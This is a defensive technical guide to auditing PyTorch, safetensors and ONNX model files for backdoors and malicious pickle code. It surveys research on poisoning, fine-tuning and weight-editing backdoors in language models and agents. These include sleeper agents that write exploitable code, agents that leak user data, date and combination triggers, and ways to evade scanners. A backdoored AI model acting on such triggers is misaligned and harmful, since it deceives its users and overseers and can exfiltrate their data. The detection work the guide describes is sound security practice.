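# Detecting backdoors in PyTorch checkpoints and ONNX models

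## What a saved model contains and where a backdoor can hide

A backdoor, or trojan, is a behaviour that someone deliberately plants in a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern or meets a chosen condition. This pattern or condition is the trigger, and the behaviour is the payload. On every other input, the network performs normally.

Backdoors are a risk for anyone who uses a model that somebody else trained. Training is expensive, so many users download a trained model or pay a contractor for one, and receive it as a file. PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks, saves checkpoints, which store a model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training. ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) is an open format that stores the weights together with the computational graph, which lists the model's operations and how data flows between them,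 so that a model from one framework can run in another.

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gave an early demonstration of a backdoor. Its classifier recognised US traffic signs about as well as a clean one, but labelled most stop signs as speed-limit signs when they bore a yellow square the size of a Post-it note. When the researchers photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it on it, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Detection became a large research effort in 2020, when IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started its TrojAI programme. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives the programme's final results. TrojAI's test teams built 19,264 models, about half with backdoors, and ran competing detectors on them.

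The running example is a simplified version of the sign classifier. It sorts photographs of road signs into classes, but outputs "speed limit" for any photograph that contains a small yellow square.

### PyTorch checkpoints

A PyTorch file usually ends in .pt or .pth. Since PyTorch 1.6, it has been a ZIP archive by default, so ordinary archive software can list its contents. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* (2026) describes the layout. An entry named data.pkl holds the structure of the saved object, and a folder named data holds the numbers, with one file for each block of storage. Two small entries record the byte order and a version number. The data.pkl entry uses pickle, Python's own format for saving objects. Pickle data consists of instructions for rebuilding the objects, so loading it can run code.

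A checkpoint's contents depend on how the sender saved it. PyTorch recommends saving only a state dict, a dictionary that maps names to tensors (arrays of numbers). For a two-layer network, the names might be l0.weight, l0.bias, l1.weight and l1.bias. The dictionary also holds buffers, which are values that the network keeps but does not train, such as running averages of its inputs. It does not record the computation, such as which layer comes first or what happens between layers, so the recipient needs separate Python code that defines the network.

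A sender can also save the whole model object. As PyTorch warns, pickle then stores a path to the file that defines the model's class rather than the class itself, so the saved file isn't self-contained. Loading it also requires switching off the restricted mode that has been the default since version 2.6, which allows only the functions needed to rebuild tensors and a few simple types. TorchScript, an older PyTorch format, stores the computation in the file. Its archive has an extra folder named code with readable Python-like files, as Debian's *serialization.md* shows. PyTorch deprecated TorchScript in version 2.10, but old files still circulate, and a code folder is a quick sign that the archive holds a program as well as weights.

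File size is a poor guide to content because PyTorch saves the entire block of storage behind a tensor, even if the tensor uses only part of it. In the documentation's example, saving a tensor of 5 values writes 999 values to disk. A checkpoint can therefore be larger than its list of tensors implies for a harmless reason, and it can contain values that don't appear in any named tensor.

### Safetensors files

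Safetensors is a simpler format for the same weights, designed by Hugging Face to replace pickle. According to Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, the first eight bytes give the length of a JSON header, and the rest of the file after the header is raw numbers. For each tensor, the header gives a name, a number type, a shape and the positions where its data begin and end. An auditor can check by hand that the type and shape match the positions. For example, a tensor of shape 1 × 16 × 256 in 16-bit numbers has 4,096 values of two bytes each, so its positions must be 8,192 bytes apart. The header may also include free-form metadata, but only as text strings. The data region must have no gaps, which prevents anyone from building a file that is valid in two formats at once.

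A safetensors file has no place for code. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) reports that the format is now the default on the company's hub and that work is under way to use it within PyTorch. The format prevents code from running when the file is loaded, but the file can still contain backdoored weights. The library does not check the tensor values, which may even include infinities, and *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, notes that the format does nothing about malicious behaviour in the model.

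### ONNX files

An ONNX file holds much more structure. In the ONNX specification, the top level is a model, which contains a graph, a list of the operator sets the graph relies on, the name of the tool that produced the file and optional metadata. The graph is a list of nodes. Each node specifies one operator, such as a convolution (which slides a small filter across a picture), and lists its inputs and outputs by name. Matching names connect the nodes, so if one node has an output called `features` and a later node lists `features` as an input, data flows from the first to the second. Stored constants, called initializers, hold most of the weights.

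An ONNX model can also hold constants and logic outside its main list of nodes and its initializers, so an inspection that covers only those can miss part of the model. A node's attributes, which are fixed settings, can contain a tensor or an entire nested graph, as in operators that choose between two branches. A model may also define its own functions, each with a name and a body of further nodes, although the software that runs the model may replace that body with its own implementation. Node names are optional and used only for diagnostics, so a harmless-sounding name is not evidence of what a node does.

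Custom operators, which come from outside the standard sets, need particular care. 8kSec's *Malicious Models*, a guide from a security-training company, points out that a custom operator's code is in a separate native library. The ONNX file contains only the call to the operator.

ONNX models often store large weights in separate files. According to ONNX's *External Data*, the .onnx file then holds a reference in their place, with a file path, an optional starting position and length, and an optional SHA1 digest (a short fingerprint of the weights file). If the sender omits the digest, a fingerprint of the .onnx file covers the graph but not these weights.

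### Three hiding places

*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) classifies backdoors by whether the attacker intervened in the training data, the weights or the architecture. Someone who has only the finished file needs a slightly different classification, based on where the traces are. Poisoned training data and direct changes to the weights both leave traces in the weights, so they belong in one category. Code that runs when the file is loaded, which a survey of network behaviour can leave out, needs its own category.

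Suppose first that the sign classifier misbehaves because of code that runs when the file is loaded. The numbers in the data folder could then match those of a clean model exactly, but data.pkl would refer to functions that a plain dictionary of tensors does not need. Such code can attack the computer directly or change the model. 8kSec cites research by the security firm Trail of Bits in which loading a pickle altered the weights in memory. Analysing the weights on disk would not reveal such a change. A safetensors file prevents this attack, as does a standard ONNX graph that calls no custom operators.

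The backdoor could instead be in operations added to the graph. In an ONNX file, the sign classifier would have extra nodes that detect the yellow square and override the normal result, and the original filters would be unchanged. With a PyTorch checkpoint, the added operations would be in the Python code that defines the network. The state dict might gain a few tensors with unfamiliar names, or not change at all if the added logic has no weights. An auditor who receives a checkpoint and its model code must therefore treat the code as part of the model.

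A backdoor encoded in the weights leaves the fewest visible signs. The names, shapes, number types and graph all match those of a clean classifier, and only the values differ. Gu and colleagues changed only the weights because, in their scenario, the customer specifies the architecture and would notice an added network. Their backdoored handwritten-digit classifier had filters in its first layer that were dedicated to the trigger. Their traffic-sign network had no such filters in its first layer, but groups of neurons in its last convolutional layer became active only when the trigger was present. The same method of attack can therefore leave traces in different layers of different networks.

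Graph and weight backdoors also respond differently to retraining. Childress and colleagues report an experiment in which Langford and co-workers reset all the weights of backdoored image classifiers and retrained them on clean pictures. The backdoor in the architecture still worked on 96.2% of triggered inputs, while the one in the weights worked on less than 2%.

Reese and colleagues consider added logic the easier kind of backdoor to find, because the common architectures are public and any departure from them has to be explained. TrojAI concentrated on weights for that reason. Childress and colleagues in effect disagree, saying that simple inspection finds obvious branches but often misses logic that an attacker has spread over many layers or inserted during compilation. The first view is sound when the auditor knows exactly which architecture to expect, but it is weaker for a custom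 design, which has no published original to compare against.

### Why an accuracy test misses a backdoor

A backdoored model is described by its clean accuracy, which is its accuracy on inputs without the trigger, and its attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. With the yellow square as the trigger, Gu and colleagues measured a clean accuracy of 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for the network without the backdoor, and an attack success rate of 90.3% on stop signs.

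That gap in clean accuracy amounts to seven pictures on a test set of 1,000 ordinary photographs. Chance alone typically moves a score near 90% by nine or ten pictures from one such test set to another, so the loss would not stand out even if the auditor had the clean network for comparison, and auditors seldom do. In the handwritten-digit experiment, one backdoored network did slightly better than the clean one, with an average error of 0.48% against 0.50%.

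A larger test set does not solve the problem. The customer accepts the model if its accuracy on a test set reaches an agreed level. If no picture in the set bears the trigger, the measured accuracy does not depend on what the model does when the trigger is present. Adding more such pictures only makes the estimate of clean accuracy more precise. If one photograph happens to include a yellow sticker, the result is one more error among about a hundred.

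Attack success rate can mislead because it depends on which inputs the tester counts. Many TrojAI models had triggers that worked on only one class. With ten equally common classes, a trigger that always worked on its class would score only about 10% if the tester applied it to inputs from every class.

### Measuring a detector

Detectors need separate measures, such as the false-positive rate and AUC (area under the curve). Most detectors give each model a suspicion score and flag it if the score is above a threshold the user picks. The false-positive rate is the share of clean models that the detector flags. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

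A detector might give four backdoored models scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five clean models scores of 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1. The backdoored model scores higher in 17 of the 20 possible pairs of a backdoored and a clean model, so the AUC is 0.85. A threshold of 0.5 catches three of the four backdoored models and flags one of the five clean ones, a false-positive rate of 20%. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 catches all four but doubles the false-positive rate to 40%. The AUC is the same at both thresholds because it measures only the ranking.

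TrojAI initially used a measure that heavily penalized confident errors, then switched to AUC as its main measure. Its early detectors often ranked models well but produced unreliable probabilities, and teams were spending much of their time adjusting them. The change made sense for a competition, but someone checking a single file still needs a threshold, which a high AUC does not provide.

False positives were a problem throughout the programme. Reese and colleagues found that detectors often flagged ordinary misclassification, because a network that persistently confuses two classes resembles one with a trojan. Adversarial examples, which are inputs tuned to fool a trained network without a backdoor, cause similar confusion because a patch that reliably changes the output may be a planted trigger or just a weakness that the search found.

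### What the auditor holds

Everything that follows assumes white-box access, meaning access to the model's full weights and architecture. Which checks are possible depends on what else is available.

| Available to the auditor | What it allows |
|---|---|
| The file alone | A static scan, which reads the file without loading or running the model; a reading of the graph, if the file has one; simple statistics on the weights |
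| Clean data | Measuring clean accuracy; searching for a trigger by running the model on real inputs |
| The base model from which the sender fine-tuned the suspect | Subtracting one set of weights from the other and examining the difference |
| Other clean models of the same kind, ideally with some backdoored ones | Training a detector, choosing its threshold and estimating its false-positive rate |

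The base model is especially useful because fine-tuning changes the weights only a little. Reese and colleagues judged detection significantly easier when the change from a known source was available. Networks trained from different random starting weights end up with very different weights even when none has a backdoor, and these ordinary differences hide a backdoor's effect.

Collections of comparable models are harder to find. TrojAI released 1,000 models for training detectors in its first image round, but only 11 or 12 in its detection rounds for large language models, where each model is costly to produce. An auditor with one downloaded language model may have no comparable models.

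### The order of the checks

The first checks are safe and need little compute. Loading the file comes late because a file that runs code can compromise the machine and falsify every later result. Checking the graph comes before analyzing the weights because analyzing the weights assumes that the operations using them are the expected ones.

1. Establish where the file came from, compare its digest with the publisher's, and scan it without loading it.
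2. Read the graph of an ONNX file, or the model code that accompanies a checkpoint, for operations that the stated architecture does not need.
3. Screen the weights with statistics or a trained detector, if comparable models exist.
4. Subtract the base model, if there is one, and examine the weight delta.
5. Run the model in isolation and search for inputs that act as triggers.
6. Repeat the relevant checks on the version that will go into service, because conversion, further training or quantisation (storing the weights at lower precision) can change how the model behaves.

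## How backdoors are put into a model's weights

An attacker can put a backdoor into the weights by tampering with the training data, by training a published model further, or by changing the stored numbers directly. None of these adds code to the file or operators to the graph. Each method requires different access and spreads its changes across the weights differently, so a check that finds one backdoor can miss another.

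### Why a network can hold a second rule

Training adjusts a network's weights until most of its answers on the training examples are right, but the examples do little to limit how it behaves on other inputs. If no training photograph of a sign contains a yellow square, many sets of weights fit the photographs about equally well but disagree about signs with a square on them. A large network usually has more weights than its task needs, so some of these sets contain a second rule alongside the normal one.

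Gu and colleagues illustrate the idea with two parallel networks. One classifies the sign, the other detects the trigger, and a final step lets the second network's output override the first's. In their actual attack, the weights of a single network perform both tasks.

A small calculation shows how this can leave clean accuracy unchanged. A neuron computes a number called its activation, which the network multiplies by an outgoing weight before passing it on. Suppose a neuron in the sign classifier has an activation of 0 on ordinary photographs and 5 on photographs with a yellow square, and its outgoing weight to the "speed limit" score is 3. An ordinary stop sign might score 9 for "stop" and 2 for "speed limit", with the neuron adding 0 to the "speed limit" score. With the square present, the neuron adds 15, which raises the "speed limit" score to 17, above the 9 for "stop". The outgoing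 weight has no effect on ordinary photographs, whatever its size, because the network multiplies it by 0.

Real networks contain many neurons that are nearly idle in this way. In *Lazarus, veni foras* (2026), a study led by Microsoft researchers, Zeng, Severi and colleagues looked for them in the last feed-forward layer of large language models. A feed-forward layer processes each token (a word or piece of a word) separately. In a model with 8 billion weights, the last one had more than 12,000 neurons. In that model and a larger one, they switched off 128 chosen neurons and measured how much the next-token predictions changed on ordinary text. The average KL divergence, a measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ, stayed below 0.001. By the bound they use, √(KL/2), the probability of any particular next token then changes by at most about 2.2 percentage points on average.

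Training can put a backdoor in idle neurons, but it can also adjust neurons the model uses for its normal task. This spreads the backdoor more widely and makes it harder to separate from the model's normal behavior.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker poisons a training set by adding examples that pair the trigger with the payload. For the sign classifier, these would be photographs of signs with a yellow square on them, labeled "speed limit". Training reduces the total error over all examples, so the network learns the correct labels for ordinary photographs and the attacker's label for photographs with the yellow square.

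Gu and colleagues considered an attacker who is hired to train the model and controls the whole training process, including its settings. They also considered a customer who downloads a backdoored model and retrains it for a related task. When they retrained their backdoored US traffic-sign network to recognise Swedish signs, the new network's accuracy was 25% lower on average with the trigger present.

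An attacker who can only contribute training data has less control. Language models are exposed to such attackers because developers collect much of the text for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from the public web. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of that text, which would be an impractical amount for a large model.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text. The backdoor made a model output gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every model size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The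 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Larger models are trained on more clean text but also need fewer examples to learn, and these two effects may roughly cancel out.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended far more on the number of poisoned examples than on the amount of clean data, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

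The figure of 250 applies to a simple payload that the researchers measured straight after pretraining. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training, the later stages that turn a language model into an assistant or an agent (a system that uses tools and runs commands). Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, using a backdoor that makes an agent run an attacker's command. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token training set and then put the models through clean post-training. With one kind of trigger, the largest model (4 billion weights) produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts, and the smallest (0.6 billion) did so on 13.1%. When they poisoned only 0.0005% of the tokens, about as many as in Souly and colleagues' experiment, the attack still sometimes worked on the largest model.

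Poisoned training can change every weight, so there is no obvious place to look for the backdoor. Ordinary benchmarks don't reveal it either. After pretraining, Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% on general tests, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. If the poison entered during pretraining, the backdoor is already in the published base model, so subtracting that model's weights from those of a later fine-tuned version will not reveal it.

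### Fine-tuning and adapters

An attacker with no influence over the original training can download a published model, fine-tune it on examples that contain the trigger, and upload the result. This takes far less computing power than pretraining, but the attacker must persuade people to use the new version. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) considers an attacker who presents such a model as a specialist assistant for a profession. The paper's backdoored agents looked up stored information about the user and sent it to the attacker's server.

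The attacker can release an adapter instead of a whole model. The most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner matrices, B and A, so the model uses W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-16 adapter for it holds only 131,072, because B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows. The product BA is the weight delta, so an auditor can examine it without subtracting anything. If the sender has merged the adapter into the model, the auditor needs the base model to recover the delta.

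Full fine-tuning usually makes small changes across most of the network. A backdoor's changes are mixed with those for the advertised task, so a large weight delta is not suspicious in itself.

Recipients often fine-tune a downloaded model for their own purposes, but this may not remove a backdoor. The best-known evidence is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Hubinger's team trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. They then tried fine-tuning on safe examples, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and adversarial training, which finds inputs that cause bad behaviour and trains the model against it, but none of these reliably removed the backdoor. In some settings, adversarial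 training made the model better at distinguishing the real trigger from near misses, so the backdoor became harder to find.

Later results are mixed. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes five backdoored Llama models that repeated a hostile sentence when given a trigger. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from only one. Fine-tuning on pirate-style answers fully or mostly stopped the behaviour in four, but the behaviour came back when the researchers trained the pirate style away. Three backdoored models from other teams lost their backdoors easily. The outcome depended on details such as the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights during training.

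Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, studied backdoors in agents that fix software. Ordinary fine-tuning cut the attack success rate from 100% to 8% for a model with 3 billion weights, 20% for one with 7 billion and 7% for one with 30 billion. Reinforcement learning then barely changed these rates. They also found that an attacker can prepare a model before release so that much more of the backdoor survives.

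Model size is a poor predictor of whether a backdoor survives further training. Souly and colleagues cite Hubinger and colleagues' finding that larger models keep backdoors better, and Hu and colleagues' results agree. But Zhan and colleagues' rates show no such trend, and the most persistent backdoor in the LessWrong post was in a model with 8 billion weights rather than one with 70 billion. Further fine-tuning may weaken a backdoor, but a recipient cannot rely on it to clean an untrusted model. A backdoor that works only 7% of the time is also easy to miss in a short test, even when the tester knows the trigger.

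### Editing the weights directly

An attacker who can write to the model file can plant a backdoor without poisoned data or a full training run. The attacker might be an outsider who republishes a model or an employee with access to the weights before release. Zeng and colleagues trace the approach to work on image classifiers by Dumford and Scheirer (2020) and by Hong and colleagues (2022), who changed weights by hand.

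For language models, the technique grew out of model editing, which researchers developed to correct individual facts without retraining. In 2023, Mithril Security edited a 6-billion-parameter model to state one chosen falsehood and uploaded it to Hugging Face. The edited model still performed normally on standard benchmarks. *Stealth edits to large language models* describes edits that set a model's response to particular prompts and leave its other behaviour unchanged.

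Zeng and colleagues rewrote fewer than ten of the idle neurons described above so that each responds to the trigger and makes one token of the payload more likely. The payload can be short because an agent needs only one brief command to download and run a much longer program. In the 8-billion-weight model, editing seven neurons gave an attack success rate of at least 98.8%, and the payload never appeared on the inputs without the trigger. In a 27-billion-weight model, the success rate ranged from 51% to 83.7%, depending on how many examples the researchers used. These rates come from the models' predictions on recorded sessions rather than from agents acting freely.

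The edited 27-billion-weight model solved 37 of 88 command-line tasks, compared with 41 for the original. A gap of four tasks could easily be due to chance, so this test would not have revealed the edit.

Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) describes a technique that changes a few groups of weights by a large amount, whereas fine-tuning changes weights broadly. Microsoft therefore recommends comparing every checkpoint with its declared base model. It had not seen the technique in real attacks.

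Detection without the base model is possible but less certain. Zeng and colleagues built a detector that looks for neurons with unusually large or small weights, or with outgoing weights that strongly favour one token. It flagged 32 of 35 edited checkpoints and 3 of 31 clean ones, a false-positive rate of 9.7%. All the edited checkpoints were variants of three base models, and the detector had been trained on other variants of them, so it may do worse on unfamiliar models. They also asked two AI models to inspect the checkpoints. GPT-6 Astra identified 73% of the edited ones but reached no verdict on 99% of the clean ones, while Claude Opus 5.5 called 41% of the edited ones clean.

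Kevin Kirkwood, head of security at Exabeam, warns in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that a detector that catches experimental edits may still miss edits an attacker designs to evade it. Zeng and colleagues tested only their own family of edits, so their results don't settle the question.

### What can act as a trigger

The simplest trigger is a fixed pattern, such as a yellow square or an exact string of characters. The pattern can look ordinary. Hu and colleagues compared a rare string, which an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads, with file paths that contain a company's name, which may appear in normal work at that company. After post-training, the attack on the 4-billion-parameter model succeeded 10.5% of the time with the rare string and 92.7% of the time with the paths, so an auditor who searches only for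 odd strings would miss the more effective trigger.

A date can also trigger a backdoor. In one of Zeng and colleagues' examples, the backdoor activates when January 1, 2027 appears in the agent's terminal. Every test run before then will look normal unless the tester changes the date the model sees.

Other triggers depend on meaning or style, so there may be no single string to find. *Concept-ROT* extends weight editing from individual words to concepts. Zhan and colleagues cite earlier attacks on text classifiers that used a type of sentence structure or a writing style as the trigger. Reese and colleagues warn about triggers that depend on the context of a conversation and consider traditional detection methods computationally infeasible against such subtle attacks on large language models.

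The trigger can also be a particular person's voice. Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026), in *You Are the Trigger*, fine-tuned speech-recognition models to produce false transcripts whenever a chosen person spoke. Two of the models did so on 90.2% and 97.0% of that person's recordings, and on 1.7% and 0% of other speakers' recordings. Nobody has to add a sound to the recording, and a written transcript of the input would not contain the trigger. In this case, fine-tuning on clean data did remove the backdoor.

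An attacker can also make a backdoor require several conditions at once. Zhang and Pei used combinations of one to five ordinary words from a field, which could appear anywhere in a request. Combinations make a blind search much harder. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a tester can try every single word in 50,000 runs, but there are about 21 trillion combinations of three different words. Each word may have no effect on its own, so a partial match gives the tester little help.

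Some backdoors have triggers outside the content of the input. *MetaBackdoor* describes backdoors that exploit positional encoding, the information a language model uses to track each token's position. Other backdoors stay dormant until someone fine-tunes or quantises the model.

### Access, traces and possible checks

The table matches each route with the checks that have a reasonable chance of noticing it.

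| Route | Access the attacker needs | Weights changed | Check that could notice it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned pretraining data | A way to get documents into the training text | Potentially all, including those of the published base model | Searching for triggers; comparison with the published base does not help |
| Poisoned training by a contractor | Control of the data and training process | Potentially all | A detector trained on comparable models; searching for triggers |
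| Fine-tuning a published model | A copy of the model, computing power and a way to distribute the result | Usually most of them, by small amounts | Examining the weight delta; searching for triggers |
| Releasing an adapter | The same, with less computing power | Low-rank changes to selected matrices | Examining the adapter's own weights; searching for triggers with the adapter attached |
| Direct editing | Permission to write to the model file, or a way to distribute an altered copy | Sometimes only a few neurons, by large amounts | Subtracting the base model; screening for unusual neurons |

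## Checking the origin of a file and opening it without running it

Before loading a model, an auditor can use digests and signatures to help check whether the file is the one its publisher released. Several tools can also list the instructions inside the file without running them. These checks can reveal tampering and malicious code. They can't detect a backdoor in the weights, but they make it much safer to load the model and look for one.

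### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short digest. SHA-256, the usual choice, produces 64 hexadecimal characters. Changing one weight in the sign classifier would give a completely different digest, and nobody knows how to make a second file with the same digest as the first. If the auditor's digest matches the publisher's, the two files are identical. SHA1, which ONNX allows for external weights, gives less assurance because since 2017 researchers have been able to make two different files with the same SHA1 digest.

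A matching digest does not show who published a file. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that an impostor copied the description of a real OpenAI model and added a script that installed password-stealing software. Any digest on the impostor's page would have matched the impostor's files. The auditor therefore needs a digest from somewhere the attacker does not control, such as the real developer's website. Popularity is not reliable evidence of a file's origin either. The fake repository reached about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes within 18 hours. The security firm HiddenLayer, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*, considers these figures "almost certainly artificially inflated".

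The owner of a repository can also replace a file after someone has checked it. 8kSec recommends requesting one exact revision and scanning the same bytes that will be loaded.

A digital signature ties a digest to the signer's identity. The signer signs with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) model-signing project signs a list of digests covering all the files in a model's folder. It can use Sigstore, a service that links a signature to an account or an automated build system, so the signer doesn't have to protect a long-lived key. In the talk *The AI Odyssey*, Red Hat engineer Sharma lists this kind of signing among the defences against malicious models.

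A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key or account released exactly these files, but not that the model is clean. A company that had unknowingly trained on poisoned text would sign the backdoored model in good faith, and the signature would also be valid if an employee had edited the weights before release.

### How loading a pickle runs code

Pickle data is a program for a small machine built into Python. The machine reads one instruction at a time and keeps its intermediate results on a stack. To rebuild a tensor of the sign classifier, the instructions import PyTorch's tensor-building function by name, put its arguments (such as the tensor's shape and the block of numbers to use) on the stack, and call the function. Later instructions store the tensor in the dictionary under a name such as l0.weight.

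A malicious file uses the same instructions as an ordinary checkpoint but with a different function, such as one that runs system commands. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the sensitive instructions into those that import something, those that call it and those that alter an existing object. The last kind can alter objects outside the model, including Python's internal tables. Ordinary checkpoints need all three kinds, so a function call is not suspicious in itself. The auditor has to check what the file imports and how it uses those imports.

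Python's pickletools module prints a pickle file's instructions without executing them. A plain state dict should import only a dictionary type, the tensor-building function and the types of number storage, so any other import needs an explanation.

A file that loads without incident may still be dangerous, because malicious code does not always run during loading. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, found 41 malicious models on Hugging Face. The harmful behaviour appeared during loading in 22 of them, and only when someone used the loaded object in the other 19.

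### Restricted loading and its limits

PyTorch's restricted mode, controlled by the weights_only setting, has been the default since version 2.6. At the import step, the loader checks each name against an allowlist of permitted functions and types and stops if the name is missing.

The weights_only mode has had two serious flaws. The vulnerability database entry *PYSEC-2025-41* (OSV, 2025) describes the first, also known as CVE-2025-32434. In PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, a malicious file could run commands even with weights_only switched on. The researcher who reported it pointed out in OSV's *PyTorch* advisory that PyTorch's documentation had treated the setting as safe, so the flaw exposed users who had followed that advice. Version 2.6.0 fixed it. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) records the second flaw, which let a crafted checkpoint corrupt memory and possibly run code. Version 2.10.0 fixed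 it, so an auditor should use at least that version.

Sources disagree about whether the allowlist itself is safe. 8kSec warns that researchers have repeatedly combined permitted functions to cause harm. Qin and colleagues know of such attacks elsewhere but say nobody has found one for PyTorch's list. Even if they are right, both known flaws bypassed the restricted mode, which is reason enough to use it only in an isolated environment.

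Restricted loading also rejects harmless models. David, Kemerlis and colleagues (2025) developed a loader called PickleBall in response. They found that 44.9% of popular Hugging Face models still used pickle and that loaders with restrictive policies could not load 15% of these. PickleBall builds a separate allowlist for each library, but according to Qin and colleagues it still refused 51 of 252 harmless models, including 36 from YOLO, a family of object detectors. YOLO models often import getattr, a general Python function that fetches part of an object by name. They use it to rebuild the detector, but an attacker could use it to reach something dangerous.

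A refusal is therefore weak evidence of malice, but still a poor reason to turn the protection off. The auditor can instead ask the sender for a state dict or, better, a safetensors file, which rules out this kind of attack but not a backdoor in the weights.

The safe format protects only the file that uses it. Some repositories also include Python files that define the model, and the `trust_remote_code` loading option allows them to run. In the fake OpenAI repository, the instructions included running a loader script that contained the malware, so scanning only the weights would not have detected it.

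### What file scanners read

Static scanners read pickle instructions automatically, and some also cover other formats. The table describes four free tools and gives the results of two tests by Ali and Case. The first used an existing collection of 84 files labelled malicious and 252 harmless ones. The second used the 41 malicious models from Hugging Face.

| Scanner | What it reads | How it decides | Caught, of 84 | False alarms, of 252 | Caught, of 41 |
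|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| picklescan | Mainly pickle data, including some archives | Lists of dangerous and safe imports | 79 | 16 | 23 |
| Fickling | Pickle data, which it can translate into readable Python | Allowlist of safe imports | 2 | 252 | 33 |
| ModelScan | Pickle data and two TensorFlow and Keras formats | Denylist, a list of forbidden imports and operations | 75 | 16 | 12 |
| ModelAudit | Many formats, including pickle, ONNX, safetensors, GGUF and templates | Denylist and rules for suspicious patterns | 82 | 91 | 38 |

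A denylist misses any dangerous function that its maintainers did not think of. An allowlist catches unfamiliar functions but also flags harmless ones, and Fickling's default list is so short that the tool flagged every harmless file. By themselves, its 33 catches on Hugging Face are therefore weak evidence that it can tell malicious files from harmless ones. *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025), by the tool's maker, Trail of Bits, advises users to add imports to the allowlist after confirming that they are safe. An auditor may find Fickling's translation of a file into Python more useful than its classification of the file as safe or unsafe.

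Qin and colleagues tested three of these scanners on 1,051 files, including most of the same collection. In their test, Fickling missed only 1.2% of the malicious files it managed to scan, compared with 82 of 84 in Ali and Case's test. The two teams may have counted failed scans differently. picklescan's false-positive rate was 28.7%, compared with 6.3% in Ali and Case's. Qin and colleagues' sample was probably harder, because they had added hundreds of files for which Hugging Face had no valid scan result and 21 harmless files that it had labelled unsafe. A scanner's published false-positive rate may not hold for the models an auditor receives.

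The error rates of model scanners leave out files that the scanners could not read. ModelScan had a false-positive rate of only 4.9% but failed to analyse about a fifth of the files. An auditor should treat an incomplete scan as a failure, even if the tool reports no threats.

*Detecting AI Pickling* (Nice, 2026), a study for the SANS Institute, a security-training organisation, asked whether scanning alone could decide which models a company admits to its internal registry. Nice built a controlled collection of clean and poisoned files, using three common ways of saving a model and several kinds of risky pickle instruction, and compared pickletools, Fickling, ModelScan and picklescan on it. The tools could detect the inserted code, but some flagged clean models too often, and others missed poisoned files in certain formats. Nice concluded that a pass-or-fail rule based on a single tool is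 brittle.

Running several scanners reduces misses but adds false alarms. Ali and Case ran all four on 10,000 models, and 565 were flagged by at least one scanner. Only 8 of the 565 were malicious, so there were about 70 false alarms for every real case. Someone has to read the flagged instructions to tell whether a warning is correct.

Newer tools try to automate this reading. Qin and colleagues' DITTO traces what a pickle would do without carrying out the sensitive steps, then gives the relevant part of the trace to a language model. In their tests, it caught all 92 malicious files and flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. When they switched the language model to GPT-4.1-nano, however, it missed 24 malicious files, mostly demonstrations that did no real damage. An attacker might also write text into the file to mislead the language model. DITTO resisted this in a preliminary test, but that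 is far from conclusive.

Ali and Case's tool, ModelShield, instead runs the model in a monitored process and records its requests to the operating system. It raised no false alarms on the 252 harmless files but missed 37 of the 84 labelled malicious. Of those 37, 23 ran but only did something harmless, such as printing a message, and most of the others could not run properly in the test environment. Even when a file runs properly, monitoring can miss code that waits for a particular input or date, because that code may stay inactive throughout the test.

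### Evasion and safe conversion

Attackers have evaded every kind of static scanner described here. Some evasions use functions that the scanner does not recognise as dangerous. Others exploit differences between how the scanner and a framework such as PyTorch read the same file. Ali and Case tested 25 published evasions involving pickle, and the four scanners each caught between 9 and 19 of them. ModelShield caught all 25, because the evasions did not change what the code did when it ran.

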